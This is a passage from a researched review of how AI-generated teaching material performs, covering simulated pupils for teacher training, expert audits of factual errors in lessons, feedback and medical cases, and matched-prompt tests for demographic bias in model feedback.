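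Telling the model which errors to make can help. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 produced an implausible mix of programming bugs without guidance, but a realistic one when researchers described the common errors and how often they occur. Someone with teaching knowledge has to supply that information. Asking the model to simulate a particular type of pupil is less reliable. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students’ Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested this with 489 questions from a US national assessment, and Kochmar told Education Week (2025) that in many cases the models could not be trusted to do it.

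In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored pupils simulated by GPT-3.5, which is much older than current models. The teachers found these pupils unusually attentive and said they did not show the frustration, fear and embarrassment seen in real classrooms. One teacher remarked that no simulated pupil ever gave up. Trainees who work only with such pupils get no practice teaching a child who has stopped trying.

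Even so, teachers in the larger project that the 12 came from had rated 79% of conversations as typical of a sixth-grader. The simulated pupils produced 68% of the words in those conversations, while real pupils produced 12–34% in the comparison transcripts. Some of those transcripts came from whole classes, where teachers talk more, but the gap is still large. If working teachers can find such conversations typical, trainees are unlikely to spot what is wrong with them.

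A simulated pupil can also drift out of character during a conversation. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five models play pupils with different levels of ADHD-related behaviour. Over nine turns of open conversation, the behaviour faded in pupils with moderate and high levels, even though their answers to a questionnaire about themselves stayed much the same. A trainee might see a restless pupil settle down and credit her own technique, when the model had drifted. Fixed questions about specific school situations removed up to 97% of the drift.

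The raters in that experiment were LLMs, and the researchers do not claim that the pupils resemble real children with ADHD. Consistency could even be harmful if the character is a stereotype, because every trainee would meet the same stereotype.

### Stereotypes in simulated pupils

There is little direct evidence on whether the simulated pupils used in teacher training carry stereotypes, and the closest comes from research on simulated people in general. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that when models played nonbinary, Middle Eastern or Hispanic people, their self-descriptions were less varied than those for some other groups and relied more on words that mark group identity. Models playing Hispanic people also sometimes switched language without being asked. A simulated pupil that did this might lead trainees to think that Hispanic children struggle with English, even in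 an exercise about fractions.

Scarlatos and colleagues warn that simulations may serve under-represented pupils less well, and recommend testing them across demographic groups before any educational use. The trainees in Cao and colleagues' study taught only one simulated pupil, Josh. A matched-prompt test could give Josh's profile and fraction problem to a simulated pupil called José and compare the two pupils' mistakes.

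## Audits of factual errors in lessons, quizzes and feedback

Researchers have audited much more AI-generated material for students than for trainee teachers. Most of it comes from universities, and medical schools have done the most checking. In the audits below, between zero and about 20% of outputs contained an error, but these figures are hard to compare because the auditors defined errors differently and counted different things.

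### How an expert audit works

In an expert audit, researchers collect a sample of a model's output, define what counts as an error, have specialists label each item, and measure how well the specialists agree. Ideally, the specialists do not know who or what wrote each item. *Generating occlusion clinical cases with large language models*, a dental study from November 2026, used this design. Two specialists, who did not know which model had written each case, rated teaching cases that Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.8-Max had produced from the same prompt. They rated accuracy alongside five other qualities, such as realism and difficulty, so a good overall score could hide a factual error.

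Errors can be hard to define. *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) audited 100-word messages that three models had written to help pupils aged 12 to 15 manage their work on an essay. When expert coders labelled a first batch of 81 messages, their kappa was −0.09, slightly worse than chance. Kappa can be this low even when coders agree most of the time. If two coders each flagged seven of the 81 messages, with no overlap, they would agree on 83% of messages and still get a kappa of −0.09. When errors are rare, nearly all the agreement is on messages with nothing wrong, and chance alone would produce most of it.

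The coders discussed their disagreements, rewrote the rubric and then agreed perfectly on another 81 messages. However, they counted a message as hallucinated only if it clearly conflicted with the prompt, for instance by offering a kind of help the prompt had not asked for. A false statement about medicine, the topic of the essay, could have gone uncounted.

The coders then labelled the remaining 432 messages, partly to provide a benchmark for LLM judges, and found apparent hallucinations in 48 (11%). These included 29 of the 144 messages from GPT-3.5-Turbo, 19 of the 144 from Gemini-Pro and none of the 144 from GPT-4-Turbo. All three models date from late 2023, so these rates are out of date.

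Specialists miss errors too. If two of them read the same material independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reader caught two-thirds of the first reader's errors, so her 10 are probably about two-thirds of the total. The estimated total is therefore 15, one more than the 14 they found between them. If the readers tend to miss the same errors, the true total will be higher.

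### Error rates per statement and per lesson

Suppose a model writes 20 history lessons, each with 40 checkable statements, and historians find 16 false ones. The error rate per statement is 16 out of 800, or 2%. The share of lessons with at least one error depends on how the false statements are spread across the lessons.

| Spread of the 16 errors | Statements with an error | Lessons with an error |
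|---|---|---|
| One each in 16 lessons | 2% | 80% |
| At random | 2% | about 56% |
| Four each in four lessons | 2% | 20% |

In these lessons, 98% of the statements are correct, but as many as four lessons in five could contain a mistake. The error rate per lesson is more useful to a teacher deciding whether to hand out a lesson without reading it first.

In two studies of doctors who used the search tool Perplexity to interpret brain scans, hallucinations affected a larger share of cases than of queries. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, they occurred in 5.1% of queries and 12.4% of patient cases. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, the figures were 5.4% and 11.5%. Doctors made an average of 2.44 queries per case in the first study and 2.12 in the second, so there were more chances for an error in each case than in a single query.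 If errors were independent, the rates per query would predict hallucinations in about 12.0% and 11.1% of cases, close to the observed rates. These were diagnostic queries rather than teaching material, but errors would accumulate in the same way in a lesson that a model writes in several sections.

### Obvious errors and convincing ones

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (November 2025) describes the largest of these audits, which is also the most informative about what errors look like. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote feedback for a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich, and 7% of the pieces of feedback contained errors.

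The auditors defined errors broadly, as anything that might mislead or confuse students in their first statistics course. One auditor, who grades the real exam, read all the feedback. A colleague checked the flagged pieces, and the two changed five labels after discussion. Nobody reread the unflagged feedback, so any error the first reader missed was not counted. The true rate under this definition is probably somewhat higher than 7%.

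The researchers suggest dividing the errors by their likely effect on students. Some are fairly obvious. One question asked how holiday spending changes with household income, and ten students correctly answered that it rises by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro. The feedback marked them wrong and gave the answer as 30 cents, because the instructor's solution put it that way. Another piece of feedback added birds and fish to a table about cat and dog owners. Errors like these waste time and annoy people, and they might mislead a student who was already unsure, but most students would realise something was wrong.

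Other errors are plausible but wrong explanations. Eight pieces of feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have a natural order (such as school grades), with nominal ones, whose categories do not (such as eye colour). A first-term student cannot easily notice this and may repeat the mistake in the real exam. The researchers expect these errors to do more lasting harm, which seems right, though they did not test it. They also do not report how many errors of each type they found, so it is unclear how much of the 7% was dangerous. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as useful, but these ratings cannot account for errors the students did not notice.

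The errors were also clustered. In 34 pieces of feedback on a question about quartiles, the model used a table from earlier in the exam instead of the new one. In 30 pieces on another question, it treated a variable recording whether a household had any children as if it recorded how many. These two mistakes account for 64 of the 167 faulty pieces, and without them the error rate would have been about 4.3%.

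Anyone setting up such a tool can easily find repeated mistakes in advance. Each of these two appeared in more than 40% of the feedback on its question, so an instructor who tried three sample answers per question before the exam would have had a better than 80% chance of seeing either one. The instructor would usually have missed rare errors, such as the birds and fish.

### An audit that found no hallucinations

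Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026), in *What Don't You Understand?*, report a much better result on a different task. They had several years of quiz data from online courses for medical students and wanted to know why students kept getting certain questions wrong. For each question, they gave GPT-4o the question, the correct answer with an explanation, the most common wrong answer and the lecture transcript. The model proposed misconceptions that might explain the wrong answer. For a question on cancer treatment, it suggested that students were confusing two ways of getting T cells (a kind of immune cell) to attack a tumour: stimulating them directly, and using antibodies to remove a brake on them.

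An immunologist rated the output for 28 questions and a physiologist rated it for 20. They judged 45 of the 48 excellent and saw no hallucinations. The other three, which they judged good, were not specific enough to the wrong answer students had chosen.

The result is encouraging, but the audit was fairly lenient. Both experts co-wrote the paper, and each worked alone, so there is no measure of agreement between them. They judged whether a student could plausibly hold the misconception, which is a weaker test than whether students actually held it. There were no hallucinations in the sample of 48, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

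The physiologist did object to one phrase. In explaining a question about carbon dioxide in a bottle, the model described the pressure as returning to atmospheric levels, although it had not started there. The output still counted as excellent because the misconceptions themselves were accurate. The Munich auditors flagged anything that might confuse a beginner, so they could easily have called this phrase an error.

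### Exam questions and clinical cases in medicine

Medical teachers often use clinical cases, short descriptions of a patient for students to interpret. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a scoping review from November 2026, covers 72 studies of LLM-written case material. Experts reviewed the output in 56 of them, which is far more checking than school material gets. The cases were often accurate, but some contained hallucinations and mistakes about treatment.

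Twenty-two of the studies assessed ten outputs or fewer. If an expert reads ten cases and finds no errors, the true share of cases with errors could still be as high as 26%. A study this small can show that a model can write a good case, but not that it does so reliably.

Audits of exam questions often rate quality instead of counting errors. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Multiple-Choice Questions for Ophthalmology Education*, ten graders with experience in eye medicine gave GPT-4's questions a median combined score of 9, the same as questions from a committee of experts. But medians can hide rare faults, and this one could still be 9 if one question in ten had the wrong answer marked as correct.

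In *Evaluation of Multiple-Choice Tests in Head and Neck Ultrasound*, four experts rated 90 questions without knowing whether doctors, GPT-4o or Gemini had written them. The doctors' questions scored better than both models' on suitability, and better than Gemini's on relevance and on how well they justified the answer. A weak justification can harm learning, since students who got the question wrong rely on it to find out why.

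Much of the research in medicine tests whether models can answer exam questions. Zhong, Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, found 42 studies on ear, nose and throat education. Of these, 33 measured the performance of models, often on exam-style questions, and only three tried out AI in teaching. A model that answers questions well may still write bad ones, because writing a multiple-choice question also requires inventing several options that are tempting but definitely wrong.

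Some generated cases also come with a model that answers students' questions. *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to draft five cases about surgical patients, which trainees and medical education consultants then edited. An LLM-based platform answered questions about each case, and assessors checked every answer twice for hallucinations. The answers need a separate check because the platform generates them after the case has been edited.

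*Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2026) mentions hallucinations in 16.67% of cases while discussing how far to trust AI feedback on medical students' patient records. That figure comes from a 2025 paper by Zhang, Huang and colleagues in *BMC Medical Education* and concerns eye cases that ChatGPT wrote for undergraduates, rather than AI feedback.

According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of that paper, case 4 was about acute glaucoma. It contained contradictory findings from an examination of the eye's drainage angle, although the patient's cornea was swollen, which normally makes the angle hard to see. Case 8, about a chalazion (a lump in the eyelid), included inappropriate ultrasound findings.

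The 16.67% figure is one in six and probably comes from two faulty eye cases out of 12. A rate of one in six implies that the number of cases was a multiple of six, and one of the faulty cases was number 8, so there must have been at least 12. If there were 12, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 48%, which is too wide to treat 16.67% as the hallucination rate of AI in medical education. The figure also counts a whole case as faulty if it contains a single error. Hu and colleagues cite the same paper for the idea that hallucinations are more common in complex cases, but a chalazion is a routine complaint.

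### Lesson plans that leave things out

A lesson plan can be accurate and still be poor. In August 2024, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, including Torrey Trust and Robert Maloy, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot write 311 eighth-grade civics lesson plans based on Massachusetts curriculum standards. They sorted the plans' 2,230 activities using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks tasks from remembering facts to evaluating and creating. About 90% of the activities called only for basic thinking, and only 6% of the lessons included multicultural content.

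A lesson on how a bill becomes law could list every stage correctly without having pupils consider whether the process works well or who has been left out of it. Trust and Maloy's figures would be more informative if compared with a matching set of plans by teachers, because many human-written worksheets also require only recall. The models are also now two years old. Still, a trainee teacher who learns to plan from examples like these could conclude that a civics lesson consists of definitions and a quiz.

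Omissions are harder to count than false statements because the auditor needs a list of what the lesson should contain. If a curriculum requires eight points and a lesson covers six, a quarter of that content is missing, even if everything in the lesson is true. The omission rate therefore depends on which list the auditor uses.

Omissions may be a more common complaint than factual errors. *Task automation and instructional planning support with large language models* (2026), a systematic review of LLMs as a tool for writing teaching resources and planning lessons, found that 14 of its 16 studies noted insufficient coverage and eight noted factual errors. These counts don't measure how much generated material contains errors, because a study counts once whether it noted one error or many. Three of the eight are themselves reviews, so only five of the 13 primary studies noted factual errors.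 One of those five interviewed people about using ChatGPT and did not inspect the output systematically.

The review shows that these studies provide little evidence about accuracy. Most took place in higher education, with small samples, and only one has teacher training listed as its setting. The studies usually judged "quality" by teachers' or learners' opinions of the material. For seven of the 16, the model is identified only as "ChatGPT", with no version, so nobody could repeat the work or tell which generation of models it applies to. The reviewers did not pool the results because the studies measured such different things.

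The review may have missed some relevant audits. The reviewers used search terms about saving time and automating tasks, and they did not search ERIC, a major database of education research, so they could easily have missed a careful count of errors in school worksheets. They also treat the weaknesses they list as features of the models and tools of 2023 to early 2025, so these weaknesses may not last.

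### What raises and lowers the error rate

The audits that counted errors differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Material | Model | What counted as an error | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics feedback | GPT-4 | Anything that might mislead a beginner | Piece of feedback | 7% of 2,389 |
| Study-support messages | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Clear conflict with the prompt | Message | 20% of 144 |
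| Study-support messages | Gemini-Pro | Clear conflict with the prompt | Message | 13% of 144 |
| Study-support messages | GPT-4-Turbo | Clear conflict with the prompt | Message | 0% of 144 |
| Student misconceptions | GPT-4o | Hallucination noticed by one expert | Quiz question | 0% of 48 |
| Eye cases | ChatGPT 4.0 | Hallucination | Whole case | 16.67%, probably of 12 |

The choice of model matters. The study-support messages provide the cleanest comparison, since all three models worked from the same prompts and the same coders judged them. The error rate was 20% for the cheapest model and zero for the most capable, although zero out of 144 is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Banerjee, Haddad and colleagues (2026), in *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, also report that accuracy varied by platform when first-year medical students in Dubai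 generated cases for their teachers to verify. Current models would probably have lower error rates on the same tasks than those in the table. Audits are slow to confirm this because they take time to do and publish. The statistics study, for example, came out more than two years after the release of the model it tested.

Grounding probably helps, but less reliably than hoped. Parker and Zavala-Cerna credit it for the absence of hallucinations in their audit. However, the Munich model also had the correct answers, and many of its errors came from using the wrong facts from the supplied material, such as when a solution gave cents where students had written euros, or when an exercise had two tables.

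Models can also repeat mistakes in the material they receive. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (2026) cites an experiment that added one invented detail to a patient description. Six models repeated or built on the detail in up to 82% of their outputs. A teacher who pastes in notes containing a wrong date may therefore find the same date in the quiz, the answer key and the feedback.

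Error rates also depend on what the model has to do. In the statistics exam, 11.1% of feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with 2.6% of feedback on right ones. A model can respond to a right answer mostly by restating the solution, but to respond to a wrong one it has to work out what the student misunderstood. Part of the gap may also exist because some questions were hard for both the students and the model. Either way, the feedback was least reliable for the students who most needed it. At these rates, teachers who tested a tool by typing in correct answers would find about a quarter as many errors as if they had typed in the same number of wrong ones.

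Subject matter also makes a difference, but these audits cannot separate its effect from the other factors that varied. No one has given the same model the same task in different subjects, such as history, chemistry and civics, and had equally strict experts check the results. The evidence on images is somewhat better. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, 35% of hallucinations involved misread scans or irrelevant sample pictures. Describing images in words can also produce errors. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, nine of the 13 hallucinations were wrong descriptions of what a condition looks like on a scan. This is a reason for extra care with generated text about diagrams, maps and graphs, even when the lesson contains no pictures.

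A single error rate for AI-generated teaching material would average over all these conditions and depend on which audits had been done. A training provider therefore needs to measure the error rate in its own material, and measure it again whenever it changes models.

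## Tests for bias in generated teaching material

Bias is often visible only across many outputs, so most auditors use matched-prompt tests, which vary one detail about a student. In *LLMs Are Biased Teachers*, first posted in 2024, Weissburg and colleagues applied these tests to generated explanations and found that the explanations varied with details such as a student's income or disability. Researchers have since extended the method to essay feedback, school counselling and tutoring.

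### How a matched-prompt test works

Suppose a school wants to know whether a feedback tool treats pupils differently according to family income. It could test the tool as follows:

1. Collect 200 real essays.
2. Write a prompt asking for feedback and make two copies. One adds "The pupil comes from a low-income family" and the other "The pupil comes from a high-income family".
3. Run both copies on every essay several times, because most models choose words partly at random and rarely give the same reply twice.
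4. Score each reply, for example by its reading level, the share of comments that are praise, or the number of criticisms of the argument.
5. Subtract one score from the other for each essay, then average the differences. Comparing replies to the same essay stops strong and weak essays from distorting the result.
6. Check that the average difference is larger than chance would produce. Running one prompt twice shows how much replies vary when nothing has changed.

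Researchers often report the result as an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (average score for group A − average score for group B) / standard deviation

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Reading level usually comes from a formula. The best known is the Flesch–Kincaid grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 8, so an average eighth-grader should be able to read it. The formula ignores content, so a shallow explanation in long sentences can score higher than a deep one in short sentences.

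Running many tests produces false alarms. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) scored AI tutors on nine measures in three subjects, and recorded a fairness violation whenever the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Three of the pupil details they varied (gender, immigration background and first language) had two values each. Those three details alone require 81 tests per tutor, and a perfectly fair tutor would fail about four of them by chance.

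### When a difference is unjustified

A difference between outputs shows bias only if the detail that caused it is a poor guide to what the pupil needs. Family income is clearly a poor guide, because the model can use the pupil's essay instead.

Other details are harder to judge. Simpler wording in feedback may help a pupil who is still learning English, but she needs comments on her argument as much as anyone else. "Disabled" is too vague to justify a simpler physics explanation, since a student who uses a wheelchair can follow the same physics as other students. A student in India who went to a Hindi-medium school may well find simple English easier, but if a model is given only the school's language, its choice of simpler English is a guess. A tutor could ask the student.

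Even a justified adaptation can do harm if it goes on too long. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for children, gives the example of a new teacher who uses AI to simplify texts for struggling readers. Those pupils also need grade-level texts, and a year of easier reading would leave them further behind.

### Simpler explanations for poorer students

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of 100 imaginary students in India and 100 in the United States, and gave the profiles to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5-32B. In one task, the model chose which of five worked problems, from easy to hard, suited the student. In another, it explained a mathematics or science problem, and the researchers estimated the explanation's grade level by averaging three readability formulas.

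Income had the most consistent effect. All four models gave high-income students more complex material, with effect sizes from 0.21 to 0.81. When GPT-4o-mini explained problems from India's engineering entrance exam, for example, its explanations averaged a grade level of 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. By the Flesch–Kincaid formula, cutting about one word from each sentence would produce a gap that size, so few students would notice it.

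The gaps were larger when a student profile combined several disadvantages. Explanations for high-income students at an IIT, one of India's elite engineering institutes, were 1.15 grade levels above those for low-income students at state colleges. The gap between the most and least privileged profiles was 2.55 grade levels.

Most models gave disabled students simpler explanations, but GPT-OSS 20B gave them more complex ones in some tests. Caste, race and gender made no significant difference in most conditions. Gupta and colleagues describe the language of schooling as having the largest single effect in India, but its effect sizes (0.14 to 0.26) are well below the largest for income.

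The paper's most striking example is a pair of explanations of the same circuit problem, one at grade 18.66 and the other at 8.42. The two profiles differ in six details, so the example cannot show which of them mattered. Both explanations also wrongly subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor, when the correct figure is about 173. A matched-prompt test cannot catch errors like this because it only looks for differences between groups.

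### Praise in place of criticism

Feedback can differ in substance even when its reading level stays the same. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models give feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays. They added one sentence about the pupil to the prompt, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student is White", and checked which words became more or less common in the feedback.

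When the prompt described the pupil as Black, feedback on identical essays used "great" and "powerful" more often and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often. When it described the pupil as Hispanic, the feedback used "English", "vocabulary" and "verb" more often. Pupils labelled as English language learners received more feedback on spelling and tense and less on argument and reasoning. GPT-4o told one pupil described as Asian to capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail".

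Tan and colleagues then listed the 20 most distinctive words for each group and measured how much of the feedback they made up. (The baseline prompt says nothing about the pupil.)

| Label in the prompt | Baseline share | Share with the label |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |

These increases probably overstate the bias, because the researchers counted the words in the same feedback they had picked them from, which made some increase almost guaranteed. The word lists for race and gender also depended heavily on the essay topic. The two topics shared only 24–38% of these words, compared with 63–72% for labels about learning needs and motivation. When the prompt gave a name such as Lakisha or Juan instead of a label, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

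Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, compared whole replies instead of single words. They turned each piece of feedback into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured the distance between the embeddings of matched replies:

cosine distance = 1 − (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| × |v₂|)

The distance is zero if two embeddings point in the same direction, and it grows as the meanings diverge.

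The first experiment swapped gendered words in 600 essays, such as "he" for "she". Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models, with effect sizes of 0.26 to 0.29, while changing female words to male ones had no significant effect on this measure. The second experiment told the models that the author was John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed one. The difference between the feedback for John and Emily was very large for Llama 3 8B (effect size 1.19), medium for GPT-4o mini (0.62) and small for GPT-5 mini (0.20). Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no such difference.

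The first experiment is weaker evidence of bias against pupils than it looks. The swapped words mostly described people in the essays, not necessarily the pupils who wrote them. Some swaps also changed facts. "Seagoing Cowboys", the name of a programme that shipped livestock to Europe after the Second World War, became "Seagoing Cowgirls". Feedback that quotes an essay will also repeat its new pronouns, which changes the embedding even if the advice is the same.

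Distance also cannot show whose feedback was better. Du and colleagues read a sample and found that girls got more exclamations and direct orders, while boys got more suggestions that left the choice to them, such as "you could". But this difference was small. On a measure of how far GPT-4o mini's feedback supported pupils' autonomy, feedback to boys scored 28, to girls 27.1 and to pupils of unstated gender 25.5.

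### Advice based on very little information

Bias seems to be greatest when a teacher tells a model almost nothing about a pupil, as a teacher in a hurry might. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al., 2026) reports a test in which six models acted as school counsellors and answered multiple-choice questions about 900 short case descriptions. Each case had 15 versions: one described "a student", and the others added a label such as "low-income" or "Asian female". The answers ran from 1 to 4, for example from going straight to work to attending a good university. The models gave 243,000 answers in total.

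When a case gave only the student's label, the models rated low-income students' graduation prospects 0.59 points below an unlabelled student's on a four-point scale and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points above, a gap of almost one point. Across all groups, the average difference from an unlabelled student was 0.19 points when cases gave vague descriptions and 0.07 when they gave concrete facts such as grades and attendance.

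The models could answer only with a letter, so they could not ask for more information, as a good counsellor would if she knew nothing about a student except her family's income. The results for the least detailed cases therefore show how models guess when they have to. They still suggest that giving the model evidence of the pupil's work and leaving out her background is an easy precaution. Most comparisons showed no clear bias. Of 756 combinations of group, topic and level of detail, 111 (15%) differed significantly from the unlabelled student after correction for the number of tests.

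### Why one output looks fine

In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) rated AI teacher assistants a "moderate risk", partly because of bias in the behaviour plans they wrote. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes the test. Researchers asked MagicSchool and Google's Gemini for plans for a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the prompt 50 times with names common among white Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans, half of them male and half female.

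Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression for Annie and "immediate" responses for Lakeesha. Its plan for Kareem did not mention responses to aggression or positive reinforcement. Google switched off the shortcut that generated these plans, but both companies said they could not reproduce the findings. Chalkbeat quotes example phrases but reports no effect size, so it is hard to tell how large the difference was.

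Prothero reports in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (2025) that Torney read the plans for Black-coded names one at a time and thought they were "pretty good". He noticed a pattern only when he compared them all with the plans for white-coded names. Each plan might be reasonable on its own, since some pupils do need an immediate response, and a teacher with one aggressive pupil has no other plans to compare it with.

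Bias of the size reported in Gupta and colleagues' study is hard to see without a large sample. The third column below gives the chance that a random output for the favoured group is more complex than a random output for the other group. With no bias, this would be 50%. The last column gives the number of outputs needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both calculations assume that scores follow a bell curve. The last also assumes unpaired outputs, and a matched design usually needs fewer.

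| Difference | Effect size | Chance the favoured group's output is more complex | Outputs needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, smallest effect | 0.21 | 56% | about 360 |
| Disability, US profiles, GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 61% | about 110 |
| Income, largest effect | 0.81 | 72% | about 25 |

A teacher with a class of 30 would probably miss even the largest of these effects, and could notice it only by reading all the outputs side by side.

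Small samples may also explain some failures to replicate. Suppose a tool recommends positive reinforcement in 80% of plans for white pupils and 60% of plans for Black pupils. A test with 50 plans per group would detect this difference only about 60% of the time, so a company could rerun the test in good faith and miss it.

Expert reviewers who read one document at a time face the same problem, however well they know the subject. A training provider therefore needs to test the tool as well as read its output, by running matched prompts and comparing the results in bulk. Someone with teaching knowledge then has to decide whether any difference is justified. Knox (2026), in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, argues that AI tools that teach, assess or track children should have to pass a bias test before winning a school district contract. One pass would not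 be enough, though. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on student selection in which the size and even the direction of the bias changed between versions of a model.

Withholding pupils' details helps reduce bias, and MagicSchool tells teachers not to enter names. But models can infer a pupil's background from her writing. Trainees, who have seen few real behaviour plans, may need particular guidance on what to enter. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises all teachers against using AI to write these plans.

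### Whose history and whose examples

Generated lessons can be biased even if the prompt mentions no pupil, because the model still chooses names, examples and points of view. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) reports on workshops in which educators in Hawaiʻi discussed AI-generated material about the islands. One educator said the material covered history from the US government's side and asked, "where's the perspective of Queen Liliuokalani?" The queen was overthrown in 1893. Another said AI had denied events that the educators knew had happened, which is a factual error as well as a bias.

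Examples matter because pupils learn new ideas by connecting them to what they already know. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026), a study of Nepal's school curriculum, warns that a pupil in South Asia may not follow a tutor who explains ideas through baseball. Using a local language may not solve this. The study cites evidence that models trained on regional languages often still reflect Western norms.

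Asking for local content helps only partly. In *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (2025), experts gave lesson plans meant to be culturally responsive an average of 3.4 for relevance to the local context, but only 2.5 for including examples from several cultures. Teachers interviewed for *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) said that getting local culture into activities took a lot of effort. One mentioned the organisation Girls Who Code in her prompts so that ChatGPT would include women in technology.

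This kind of bias is sometimes visible in a single document. A Hawaiian teacher can see that the queen is missing from a lesson on the overthrow of the Hawaiian Kingdom, but a teacher elsewhere might not, so a provider should choose at least one reviewer who knows the community that the lesson is about. To find patterns across a course of 40 scenarios, a reviewer can list every person's name and role. Unlike a matched-prompt test, this takes only an hour or two and requires no statistics.

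### Newer models and overcorrection

Bias varies a lot between models, so developers can probably reduce it. In Adamczyk and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's output for 13 of the 14 labelled groups was about the same as for an unlabelled student, while Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gaps between rich and poor students. GPT-5.2's figures are averages over six topics, so biases in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Still, the raw differences were small at every level of detail.

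More capable models are not necessarily fairer, however. Zhao and colleagues tested five AI tutors with a simulated student, and the smallest model was the most consistent. The four more capable tutors, including GPT-5-mini, all had wide gaps between groups. Extra training in how to tutor changed where the bias appeared but did not remove it. In this study, first language and immigration background mattered more than gender or income, whereas income stood out in the studies of explanations and counselling. The findings may differ because the studies used different tasks, models and measures. Given this disagreement, a provider cannot assume it knows which groups to test. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

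Some models favour groups that have historically faced discrimination. When given only a label, the counselling models rated African American girls' college prospects 0.37 points higher than an unlabelled student's. When a case described a student as unmotivated but gave no grades, nearly every labelled group scored higher than the unlabelled student. Adamczyk and colleagues suspect that training to remove bias overcorrected in these cases. Higher ratings can also do harm if they hide a pupil's need for help.

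The choice of comparison affects how such results look. If a model rates every labelled pupil half a point higher than an unlabelled one, each labelled group appears to benefit from bias, even though the model treats those groups equally. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that describing a pupil as White increased the use of words typical of feedback to Black pupils by about a third. Part of the effect of a racial label therefore comes from mentioning race at all. Auditors should compare groups with each other as well as with an unlabelled pupil.

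### Human teachers have similar biases

Much of this resembles how teachers behave. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which teachers, especially white teachers, gave minority students more praise and less criticism, in some cases for fear of seeming racist. Adamczyk and colleagues cite studies in which teachers expected less of poorer pupils than of others with the same attainment, and more of Asian pupils in mathematics. The favourable ratings for African American girls are an exception, since teachers have tended to underestimate Black pupils.

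These comparisons cannot show whether teachers or models are more biased, because none of these studies tested teachers on the same matched prompts. In a fair test, each teacher would see only one version of an essay, and researchers would compare averages across several hundred teachers.

A model's bias can spread further than a teacher's. Teachers differ, so a pupil whom one teacher underestimates may do better with another the next year. If all her teachers use the same model, she may meet the same bias every year. But a developer can test a model with thousands of matched prompts in a day and correct it for every school at once, which nobody can do with teachers.

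The similarity also limits what expert review can achieve. A reviewer who softens her own criticism of minority pupils will probably find nothing wrong with generated feedback that does the same.

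## Experiments on learners who are given wrong information

Auditors can count the errors in generated material, but measuring how those errors affect learners requires an experiment. Two experiments presented at the same conference in July 2025 had results that seem to conflict. A chatbot's mistakes cut learners' accuracy by more than half in one, while in the other, people whose feedback always contained a mistake learned more than people who got no feedback.

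### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the lesson topics. They put it in a learning environment like an online course website, where 177 college students and adult learners worked through practice problems. Participants could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked, consult an online textbook and search the web. Every reply had a button under it for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small payment for using it.

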